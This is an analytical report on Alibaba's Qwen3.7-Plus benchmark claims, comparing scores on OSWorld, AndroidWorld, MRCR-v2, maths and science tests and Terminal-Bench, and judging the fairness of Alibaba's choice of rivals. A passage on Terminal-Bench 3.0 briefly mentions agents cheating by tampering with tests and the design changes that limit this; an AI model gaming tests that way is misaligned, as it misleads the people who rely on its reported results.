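The 10.8-point gain over Qwen3.6-Plus is good evidence of progress, because Alibaba made both models and could test them in the same way. The gain is also larger than Alibaba's reported 8.7-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and was measured on nearly 18 times as many test items.

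### Phones and desktops

AndroidWorld tests whole tasks on a simulated Android phone. Alibaba reported 81.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 70.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder, the charts also show Qwen3.7-Plus well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But the test has become less useful for comparing the best agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that specialized agents can already complete nearly all of its simpler, single-app tasks. MobileWorld, a newer alternative, has 201 longer tasks that often require several apps.

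OSWorld-Verified does the same for desktop computers. Its 369 tasks involve web browsers, office programs and other ordinary software, and a script checks each result (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *OSWorld*, 2024). The "Verified" version dates from July 2025, when the developers repaired faulty tasks. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive.

Alibaba reported OSWorld-Verified scores of 73.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 75.0% for GPT-5.4. The Qwen3.7-Plus score has better support than almost any other in Alibaba's comparison because it also appears among the benchmark team's official results. Yutori, a company that makes its own computer-use agent, lists those results in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The benchmark team verifies a result by running the agent itself or, for institutions it trusts, by accepting detailed records of the run. The leaderboard does not show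 which method the team used for Alibaba.

The official entry, dated 25 May, comes from a single run with a limit of 100 steps per task. The agent worked from screenshots, without a written description of the buttons and menus, and could not write code to bypass them.

GPT-5.4's 1.7-point lead corresponds to about six tasks, and the standard error of that lead is over 3 points. GPT-5.4 also has no entry on the official leaderboard, so its score may come from a different harness. Harnesses affect scores on this test too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller relative of Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a program that can also write code. Kimi K2.6 has an official score of 73.1%, less than one task below Qwen3.7-Plus.

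In the original OSWorld study, people completed about 72% of the tasks. By that standard, Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 are about as good as people at short desktop tasks.

### Why is its score on OSWorld 2.0 only 2.8%?

Qwen3.7-Plus is also listed at 2.8% on OSWorld 2.0, a separate test released in late June 2026, after Alibaba launched the model. That score matches 3 of the test's 108 tasks. It almost certainly comes from the test's public leaderboard, which is the source for Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Epoch AI's chart shows the share of tasks an agent fully completed within 500 steps.

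The tasks are far longer than those in OSWorld-Verified. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, working through an outdated company website, finding the right amount among messy receipts and tracing the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the job partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits the claim.

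Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete a task. Even an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would complete only a quarter of its tasks. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks, although it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

A low percentage was therefore to be expected, and the 2.8% is imprecise because it reflects only three successes (95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8%). The partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, is a better basis for comparison. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 21.5% for Qwen3.7-Plus at 500 steps and 16.6% at 300.

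Both columns in this table contain official results from the benchmark's developers, and all three models had the same step limits.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 41.5% |

The three models scored nearly the same on short tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned almost twice as much credit on long ones. The leaderboard lists Qwen3.7-Plus with thinking on, so thinking mode does not explain the gap. It has no entry for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 is the larger model in the same family as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it would probably also have beaten Qwen3.7-Plus by a wide margin.

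Alibaba reported the 30.6% listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it released a later model. In that run, Gemini could send several actions at once, while Qwen3.7-Plus ran with the standard setting, so the 9.1-point gap may partly reflect the setup.

Accurate clicking does not seem to be the main obstacle on these tasks. The paper found that agents handled individual actions well but forgot stated conditions, missed new information, guessed instead of asking the user and failed to check their work. Alibaba's later results fit this explanation. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives its specialized screen agent a score of 81.5% on ScreenSpot Pro, only 2.5 points above Qwen3.7-Plus, but a partial score of 40.0% on OSWorld 2.0, nearly double that of Qwen3.7-Plus. The agent's harness may account for some of that improvement.

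### Finding details in long texts

MRCR-v2 tests whether a model can reproduce a particular item from among several similar ones hidden in a long conversation. Alibaba reported 91.7% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 85.9% for Qwen3.6-Plus, 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Alibaba tested Qwen3.7-Max on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens with eight hidden items, following a method published by Google DeepMind. Digital Applied gives the same length for Qwen3.7-Plus.

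That is about an eighth of the million tokens that Qwen3.7-Plus can accept, so the result does not show how well the model uses its full window. Retrieving a passage is also easier than drawing conclusions from several. On Artificial Analysis's outside test of reasoning over long documents, Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead by almost six points.

### Wins and losses against each rival

Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 each lead on four of the tests described here, counting only tests where both models have a score or where The Decoder reports their order. This count uses Alibaba's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on MCP-Atlas. With the figure from LLM Stats, Qwen3.7-Plus would lead five to three.

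Counting wins gives small and large gaps the same weight. Qwen3.7-Plus beat Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point, and both of its OSWorld results differ from Kimi K2.6's by less than one point. The tests it shares with GPT-5.4 all involve screens, so they don't show which model is better at software repair. No test in this group has scores for both Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.1.

| Rival | Qwen3.7-Plus ahead | Qwen3.7-Plus behind |
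|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 (SWE-bench Pro, ScreenSpot Pro, AndroidWorld, MRCR-v2) | 4 (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, MCP-Atlas, GDPval-AA) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 (ScreenSpot Pro, AndroidWorld) | 1 (OSWorld-Verified) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (ScreenSpot Pro, AndroidWorld) | 1 (OSWorld 2.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 (MRCR-v2) | 1 (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 (OSWorld-Verified) | 2 (SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld 2.0) |
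| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 (ScreenSpot Pro, MRCR-v2) | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 4 (all three SWE-bench tests, MCP-Atlas) |

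## Does it fall behind on logic, mathematics and science?

Qwen3.7-Plus trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.0 to 5.3 points on the three mathematics and science tests with reported scores for both. It beats GLM-5.1 on the same tests. Nobody appears to have published a Qwen3.7-Plus score on a test of written logic puzzles, and the claim that the model is weak at "pure logic" seems to come from a loose rewrite of a review.

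### Who said it was weak at "pure logic"?

In *Alibaba shifts Qwen toward full agent workflows*, a rewrite of The Decoder's review, Developments Today writes that the model "falls short in pure logic benchmarks". It attributes this finding to The Decoder but names no such benchmark.

The Decoder's review has a heading that reads "GUI tasks shine, hard reasoning tests don't", which is the closest it comes to saying that Qwen3.7-Plus falls behind on logic, mathematics and science. (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is a screen with buttons and menus.) The only reasoning test the review names as a weakness is MedXpertQA-MM, on which Qwen3.7-Plus scored 71.0%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, whose scores the review doesn't give. MedXpertQA-MM consists of expert medical questions that come with images, so wrong answers could come mostly from missing medical knowledge or misread images rather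 than weak logic.

The Decoder does use the word "pure" in a picture caption, which says the model trails rivals such as Claude Opus 4.6 on several "pure coding and agent benchmarks". Developments Today may have blended the caption with the heading. The Decoder could also have edited its article after the rewrite appeared.

VentureBeat's article, which NextGenGadgetsAI reposted, calls Qwen3.7-Plus "competitive, yet sub state-of-the-art" and places it below Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 overall. The article doesn't name a logic, mathematics or science test. The two benchmarks it then cites are Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ScreenSpot Pro, and Qwen3.7-Plus leads in every comparison the article gives for them.

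Alibaba makes modest claims about Qwen3.7-Plus's reasoning. On its developer channel, Alibaba Cloud says the model is among the leading "Plus-level" systems on hard science and mathematics tests, which compares it with mid-priced models rather than the best. In its launch summary, Alibaba Cloud praises the model's coding, tool use and planning but doesn't mention logic, mathematics or science.

### What could "pure logic" mean?

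The phrase could refer to at least four things, and Alibaba tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

- **Formal puzzles** supply every fact the solver needs. ZebraLogic, for example, gives clues about a row of houses, and the model has to deduce who lives in each one. In ARC-AGI, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Alibaba's developer channel lists no text test of this kind.
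- **Competition mathematics** needs some knowledge, but mostly long chains of deduction. Alibaba reported results on HMMT, IMOAnswerBench and Apex.
- **Expert science questions** combine reasoning with specialist knowledge. Alibaba reported results on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.
- **Reasoning without tools** means answering without a search engine or a program to do the calculations. It can apply to any subject.

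Alibaba did run several tests of reasoning about images. According to the company's developer channel, Qwen3.7-Plus leads on BabyVision, which covers basic visual and spatial skills, and on MathVision, which has mathematics problems with diagrams. The Decoder also found that the model came first on some visual reasoning tests. These are the closest Alibaba came to testing puzzles, but a model with sound logic can still fail them by misreading the picture.

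In Alibaba's demonstrations, the model also solved jigsaws, mazes and spot-the-difference pictures by turning each puzzle into code and running it. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the model can solve them by reasoning alone.

### Have outsiders tested it on puzzles?

Neither Qwen3.7-Plus nor its sister model, Qwen3.7-Max, has a known score on ARC-AGI, ZebraLogic or SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. CodingFleet, a site that sells access to AI models, lists GPT-5.5's score on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the grid test, as 85% and Qwen3.7-Max's as "unknown".

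The nearest outside result is for the older Qwen3.5-Plus, which Alibaba released in February 2026. Epoch AI lists it at 17% on Mystery Game Puzzles, where the best model scored 95%. It came much closer to the top score on a practice version of a mathematics competition (87% against 100%) and on GPQA Diamond (85% against 97%).

Given that result, Qwen models may be weaker at puzzles than their mathematics scores suggest. But it is a single test, and Alibaba released two more generations of Plus in the following four months, so the score can't replace one from Qwen3.7-Plus itself.

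### The scores in mathematics and science

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, and the scores below are for models working without tools. The HMMT test uses problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for secondary-school students. IMOAnswerBench has 400 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each with a short answer that a program can check. Apex has 12 competition problems that the testing project MathArena chose because the best models of 2025 almost always failed them.

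| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.3% | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.2% | 94.3% | 92.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.7% | 40.0% | 37.7% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 41.4% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 92.9% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 82.6% | 87.3% | 97.1% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 86.0% | – | 89.8% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
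| Apex | 22.7% | – | 38.3% | – | – | 44.5% |

Alibaba reported the scores for Qwen3.7-Plus. The figures for Qwen3.7-Max and Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores on IMOAnswerBench and Apex, come from Alibaba Cloud's announcement of Qwen3.7-Max. The GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro columns, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores on Humanity's Last Exam and HMMT, come from a table on AlphaNeural that appears to be a copy of the model card for GLM-5.2, a later model from Z.ai.

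The copied table matches Alibaba's announcement on most of the scores they share, including three of Max's. The exception is Max's GPQA Diamond score, which is 90% in the table and 92.4% in the announcement. That difference is larger than the gap between Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same test.

GPT-5.4 is missing from both sources. AI Stats, a directory of benchmark scores, lists it at 92.8% on GPQA Diamond, 2.5 points above Qwen3.7-Plus. No comparable figures for Kimi K2.6 were found.

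### Which gaps are too large to be luck?

Humanity's Last Exam provides the best evidence that Qwen3.7-Plus is behind Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3.7-Plus scores 5.3 points lower, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference (about 1.4 points with 2,500 questions). It also trails DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 3.0 points, about twice the standard error, so that gap is probably real too.

The GPQA Diamond results show no clear difference. One point is about two of the 198 questions, and even GPT-5.4's lead is only five questions. The HMMT gap of 3.3 points is about one problem, since the contest's main individual rounds have 30 problems.

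DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 15.6-point lead on Apex is large but uncertain, because Apex has only 12 problems and the lead corresponds to about two of them. If the problems are treated as a sample of very hard mathematics in general, the standard error is well over 10 points.

Qwen3.7-Plus beats GLM-5.1 on all four tests they share, including by 10.3 points on HMMT. It does better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at competition mathematics, leading by 5.6 points on HMMT and 5.0 on IMOAnswerBench, but worse on expert questions, trailing by 4.0 on GPQA Diamond and 10.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini's mathematics scores come from Z.ai, which competes with Google.

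### Outside scores agree with Alibaba's

Artificial Analysis measured 90.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus on GPQA Diamond, according to LLMBase, while Alibaba reports 90.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, LLMBase lists 33.4%, Alibaba reports 34.7%, and Artificial Analysis' later comparison page, *GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) vs. Qwen3.7 Plus*, lists 36%.

The agreement is much closer than on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Vals AI's score was 11.2 points below Alibaba's. Question-and-answer tests are easier to repeat because they need no container or harness, and slow hardware doesn't normally cut an answer short. The prompt can still affect the score. For reasoning tests, Alibaba Cloud recommends instructing Qwen3.7-Max to use very high effort, check its assumptions and consider alternatives. Alibaba may have used the same instruction for Plus, but if so, the outside results suggest that it didn't raise these two scores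 by much.

Atlas Cloud gave both Qwen models 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and each solved 14. Fifteen problems are too few to separate the models, and the exam is too easy for them. In the table on AlphaNeural, Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 all score between 94.6% and 97% on the 2026 exam. The 2025 problems had also been public for more than a year, so either model could have been trained on them.

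Artificial Analysis also tested Qwen3.7-Plus on CritPt, a set of unpublished problems that resemble small physics research projects. It solved 9.1%. In AlphaNeural's table, GLM-5.1 solved 4.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12.9% and Qwen3.7-Max 13.4%. Each percentage matches a whole number of correct answers in 350 attempts (five at each of 70 problems), so the scores probably come from the same kind of test. On that basis, Qwen3.7-Plus had 32 correct answers and Qwen3.7-Max had 47.

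Max's 4.3-point lead over Plus on CritPt is about the size of its standard error. The lead shrinks to 2.3 points if Max's score is 11.4%, the figure that LLM Stats lists and says Alibaba reported. AlphaNeural's table has no CritPt score for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, only for their successors.

### Does it fall further behind as the questions get harder?

Percentage points are a poor measure of how Qwen3.7-Plus compares with its rivals on these tests. It is within a few points of them on tests where everyone scores around 90%, and much further behind on Apex, so it appears to fall behind. But two models that both score above 90% can't be more than ten points apart, however different they are. Gaps are also small when both scores are near zero, as on CritPt.

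The ratio of right answers to wrong ones avoids this problem. On HMMT, Qwen3.7-Plus gives about 13 right answers for each wrong one and Qwen3.7-Max gives about 33, so Max's ratio is 2.6 times as high, although it leads by only 4.2 points. The table below shows the ratios for all six tests, starting with Max's highest-scoring test. Max is the most useful comparison because it has a score on every test and Alibaba made both models.

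| Test | Max's lead in points | Right answers per wrong answer, Plus | Right answers per wrong answer, Max | Max's ratio divided by Plus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 4.2 | 13.1 | 33.5 | 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.1 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 1.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 4.0 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Apex | 21.8 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.7 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| CritPt | 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

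The ratios in the last column don't rise steadily with difficulty. Max's advantage is about as large on HMMT, its easiest test, as on Apex, and smaller on the two tests with the lowest scores. HMMT and Apex have the fewest problems, so luck affects their ratios most. The evidence supports the conclusion that Qwen3.7-Plus is generally weaker than Max, but not that it handles ordinary problems well and fails on hard ones.

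These results also cast some doubt on the description of Plus as Max's text model with vision added. The two scored nearly the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at launch, but Max leads on all six of these tests, and its 6.7-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam is almost five times the standard error. Alibaba may have built Plus on a smaller text model from the same series, or weakened its text reasoning somewhat while training it to handle images. It hasn't said whether either is true.

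### How much do tools change the result?

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rise sharply when models can use tools such as web search, and some models gain much more than others. In AlphaNeural's table, GLM-5.1 goes from 31% to 52.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 37.7% to 48.2%, and Qwen3.7-Max from 41.4% to 53.5%. Qwen3.7-Max leads GLM-5.1 by 10.4 points without tools but by only 1.2 with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads GLM-5.1 without tools and trails it with them.

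Qwen3.7-Plus has no known score with tools, so it is unclear whether tools would change its 5.3-point deficit to Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking without tools is more relevant to a chatbot that answers from memory, and it may not apply to an agent with a command line and a search engine.

### Why might it do better at a terminal than in an exam?

Any explanation is conjecture. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba has not disclosed Max's size, architecture, training data or training methods, and the model directory ApX lists the size of Plus as undisclosed.

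Qwen3.7-Plus's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 at terminal work may also be smaller than Alibaba's charts suggest, since outside testers found no clear one.

Alibaba's training priorities could explain any remaining difference. Alibaba Cloud says it greatly expanded the number and variety of simulated working environments in which it trains the Qwen3.7 models, and that skill in these environments carries over to new ones. The change from the previous model fits this explanation. Alibaba reported large gains in terminal work and screen grounding, but none on GPQA Diamond, where AI Stats lists Qwen3.6-Plus at 90.4%. GPQA Diamond left less room for improvement, but a higher score was possible, since the best that Epoch AI has recorded is 97%.

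Terminal work also lets an agent learn from an error message and try something else, whereas an exam question usually allows one answer and gives no feedback. Developments Today similarly suggests that the model may do better when its surroundings provide structure, but it bases this on the unsupported remark about logic tests.

Models with nearly equal maths scores can differ widely at optimising code. Qwen3.7-Max scored 90.0% on IMOAnswerBench and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 89.8%, but their results were far apart when Alibaba asked several models to speed up a small program that runs on a specialised chip. Max had no documentation for the chip and, according to Alibaba, had never encountered it in training. It worked for about 35 hours, tested 432 versions and made the program ten times faster, still finding improvements after 30 hours. Under the same conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made it 3.3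 times faster. Alibaba ran the experiment itself, reported only one task and gave no result for Qwen3.7-Plus.

Limited knowledge could also lower Qwen3.7-Plus's scores. Smaller models generally store fewer rare facts, and many questions in Humanity's Last Exam depend on such facts. Qwen3.7-Plus's low price is weak evidence that it is smaller than Max, because companies also set prices for commercial reasons. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual reliability, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 1 on a scale from −100 to 100, meaning it gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 21.

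However, its knowledge is not poor in every area. ApX lists it at 88.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the third-highest score in that directory. A shortage of facts also wouldn't explain why Max also leads in competition mathematics, which requires few facts.

Qwen3.7-Plus probably doesn't lag because it reasons too little. Artificial Analysis recorded an average of about 25,000 reasoning tokens per task for Qwen3.7-Plus across the tests in its current index, and 10,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% on Humanity's Last Exam, 11 points higher than Qwen3.7-Plus, and solved 29% of the CritPt problems, about three times as many.

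## Were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 current rivals?

Neither model was current by 1 June 2026. Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4.6 twice, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.4 once. Qwen3.7-Plus's reported lead of 4.9 points over Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks to 0.9 points against the next version, Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's reported score is 12.4 points higher than Qwen3.7-Plus's. The Chinese models in Alibaba's comparison were still current.

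### What was on sale on 1 June 2026?

Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, six weeks before Claude Opus 4.8, as Hall noted on the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* dates that model's release to 28 May, four days before Alibaba put Qwen3.7-Plus on general sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April, and customers could use GPT‑5.5 through the API from the next day.

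Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but only a few organisations could use it. Alibaba had no reason to include a model its customers couldn't buy.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Reported score, version 2.0 | Vals AI, version 2.0 | Vals AI, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 82.7% | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | – | 70.0% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 69.4% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
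| Qwen3.7-Plus | 1 June | 70.3% | – | 52.8% |

Anthropic's reported score for Claude Opus 4.8, 74.6%, is from version 2.1, according to the software company Vellum, which cites Anthropic's own documentation.

On version 2.0, Vals AI scored both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at 58.4%, so the newer models scored 10 to 15 points higher than the ones Alibaba chose. The last column allows a direct comparison with Qwen3.7-Plus because the tester, harness and benchmark version are the same. Qwen3.7-Plus trails Claude Opus 4.7 by 15.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 by 19.1 and GPT-5.5 by 23.6. Each gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

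Including newer rivals would have changed other parts of Alibaba's comparison too. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 57.6%, practically level with Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenAI lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. Alibaba used its own corrected tasks, so the Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 4.7 scores are not strictly comparable. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, about five points above Qwen3.7-Plus.

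The choice of Claude version may have mattered most on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of clicking on high-resolution screens, where Alibaba reported a 29.5-point lead. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, and Anthropic says this gives it more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 probably had to work from a smaller copy of each screenshot, a limit that a customer who bought Claude in June would not have faced.

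### Was the choice of rivals fair?

Price is the best argument in Alibaba's favour. Qwen3.7-Plus costs a small fraction of the price of the American flagships, so few buyers would expect it to match the newest of them. If a cheap model really has caught up with an expensive one from a few months earlier, that is useful to know.

This argument works for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, exactly twice GPT-5.4's prices, so GPT-5.4 remained a sensible purchase for some customers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens for the same work, which would narrow the difference in cost.

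It does not work for Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic charged the same $5 and $25 for versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic calls 4.7 a "direct upgrade", though it can cost somewhat more per job because it splits the same text into up to 35% more tokens and reasons for longer at high effort settings.

Price doesn't seem to have been Alibaba's reason anyway. In May, Alibaba Cloud compared its expensive flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, with Claude Opus 4.6 as well.

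Alibaba could have made an honest case for Qwen3.7-Plus by comparing it with the smaller American models, which are closer to it in price. On version 2.1, Vals AI measured 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 53.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 52.8% for Qwen3.7-Plus. The gaps between Qwen3.7-Plus and the other three are smaller than their standard errors. Qwen3.7-Plus was also the cheapest, at $0.10 per attempt, compared with $0.15 for Gemini 3 Flash, $0.29 for GPT-5.4 mini and $0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

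Timing is a reasonable excuse for leaving out Claude Opus 4.8. Benchmark tables take time to prepare, and Digital Applied found an internal date of 21 May on Alibaba's launch post, a week before that model was released. Timing is a weaker excuse for leaving out Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which by then had been out for five weeks and four weeks respectively. OpenAI included Claude Opus 4.7 in its own tables a week after that model's release.

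Alibaba could have added Claude Opus 4.7 to the Terminal-Bench comparison with almost no work. It appears to have copied the 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, and it could also have copied the 69.4% for the newer model. For ScreenSpot Pro and the corrected SWE-bench Pro, however, Alibaba may have had to run the tests itself.

Any rivals chosen for the comparison would soon have been out of date. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led one major ranking for only about a week before Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, overtook it.

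Alibaba's charts named the versions, so a careful reader could see that the comparison was with Claude Opus 4.6. But when someone shortens the result to "beats Claude", most readers will assume it means the Claude they can buy today. Headlines often drop the version number, as in EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026), about a later Qwen model. The article gives the version, but many people read only the headline.

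### Were the Chinese rivals current?

Yes. Vals AI's table of 4 June contains nothing newer from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai than the three models Alibaba chose.

GLM-5.1 was the first to fall behind. By 17 June, Z.ai had a successor, GLM 5.2, which Vals AI described as the state of the art among open-weight models on its index (*GLM 5.2 is the new open-weight SOTA on the Vals Index*, 2026). Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 in mid-July. Alibaba could not have included either model in its June tables.

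The comparison therefore put Qwen3.7-Plus beside the latest Chinese models but older versions of Claude and GPT. A reader who assumed all the rivals were equally recent would have overestimated how far Chinese companies had caught up with American ones.

### How far has the field moved since?

After retiring Terminal-Bench 2.0, Vals AI used version 2.1 until October 2026. In its final table for that version, dated 1 October, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 87.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 87.3%. Qwen3.7-Plus was 57th of 76 entries.

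Qwen3.7-Plus has also lost its price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.0% at $0.05 per attempt, 26 points higher than Qwen3.7-Plus at half the cost. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 76.4% at $0.02 per attempt, or about 3 cents per solved task, compared with 19 cents for Qwen3.7-Plus.

### What did Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 change?

The Terminal-Bench team built version 3.0 to be much harder. Its 74 tasks span seven fields, and agents may have to produce a chip design, a formal proof, a music score or a model of a mechanical part. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the best result at launch, 34.4%.

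A harder test can separate strong models better. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1, which happens to match Alibaba's reported lead over Claude Opus 4.6. On version 3.0, it led by 12.7 points. If each score came from a single run, the gap grew from about 0.8 to 1.7 times its standard error. That is stronger evidence of a real difference, but still below the usual threshold of two standard errors.

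Version 3.0 also changed how the tests work:

- The automatic tests run in a separate container. When an attempt ends, the system copies the agent's files there for grading, so the agent has fewer ways to cheat by tampering with the tests. If the developers later repair a faulty test, they can grade the old files again without repeating the attempt.
- The agent knows how long it has. This gives it a reason to save a usable result before the deadline, something the agent in the logged Yelp attempt had not done when the log ended.
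- The agent can use the internet, but its instructions forbid it to look for solutions or hints for the particular task. The developers found this "surprisingly effective".

Terminal-Bench 4.0 addressed the run settings, which cause much of the doubt about Alibaba's comparison. Every task now has the same eight-hour limit, longer than the five hours Alibaba gave Qwen3.7-Max on version 2.0. The Terminal-Bench team reports that the leading models now rarely or never run out of time, so a slow API or an unusually generous limit should affect scores much less.

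The team set the memory and processor limits using the method in Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise. It first ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose lower limits that did not affect the final scores. A company should now gain little by giving its model extra memory.

The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two had publicly available solutions, and two caused models to refuse. The other two had unresolved faults or did not work on every system. Snorkel AI confirms that 66 tasks remain.

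A change to the first part of the version number now means testers must rerun their models, a change to the second means they only need to regrade old attempts, and a change to the third leaves scores valid. Under this rule, version 2.1 would have needed a new first number, because its repairs changed instructions and resources as well as tests. Calling it 2.1 made its scores look more comparable to those from 2.0 than they were.

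Companies can still choose a harness that suits their model, and slower models can still hit limits. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time, even with eight hours, or exceeded the maximum reply length. Chance matters slightly more than before because there are only 66 tasks. At scores around 65%, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is about 8 points, compared with 7 in Alibaba's original comparison.

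The leading scores are again close, with only about two tasks separating first place from third. On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 67.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%.

### Did Alibaba's later claims hold up?

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026 and called it "second only to Fable 5" (Feng, 2026, *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*). This time Alibaba compared its flagship with the best Claude model on general sale, but it offered no benchmark results to support the claim, as Hsiao (2026) pointed out the next day in *Alibaba pitches Qwen3.8 Max as 'second only to Fable 5'*.

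The results came with the full release in August. Alibaba reported 86.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Vals AI measured 67.4%.

| Model | Alibaba's figure, version 2.1 | Vals AI, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.6% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 74.5% | 61.1% |

Vals AI's scores are lower than Alibaba's for all three models, and the difference is largest for Qwen3.8-Max, at 19.2 points. Qwen3.8-Max leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.0 points in Alibaba's figures but trails it by 4.5 in Vals AI's. Its lead over Qwen3.7-Max falls from 12.1 points to 6.4. Neither of Vals AI's gaps is larger than its standard error, so the order of the models remains uncertain, but Vals AI's results give buyers a reason to trust Alibaba's figures less.

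Time limits may explain part of the difference. On GDPval-AA, the test of office work, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, up from 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. A model that works this thoroughly will do better when it has hours to finish a task rather than minutes.

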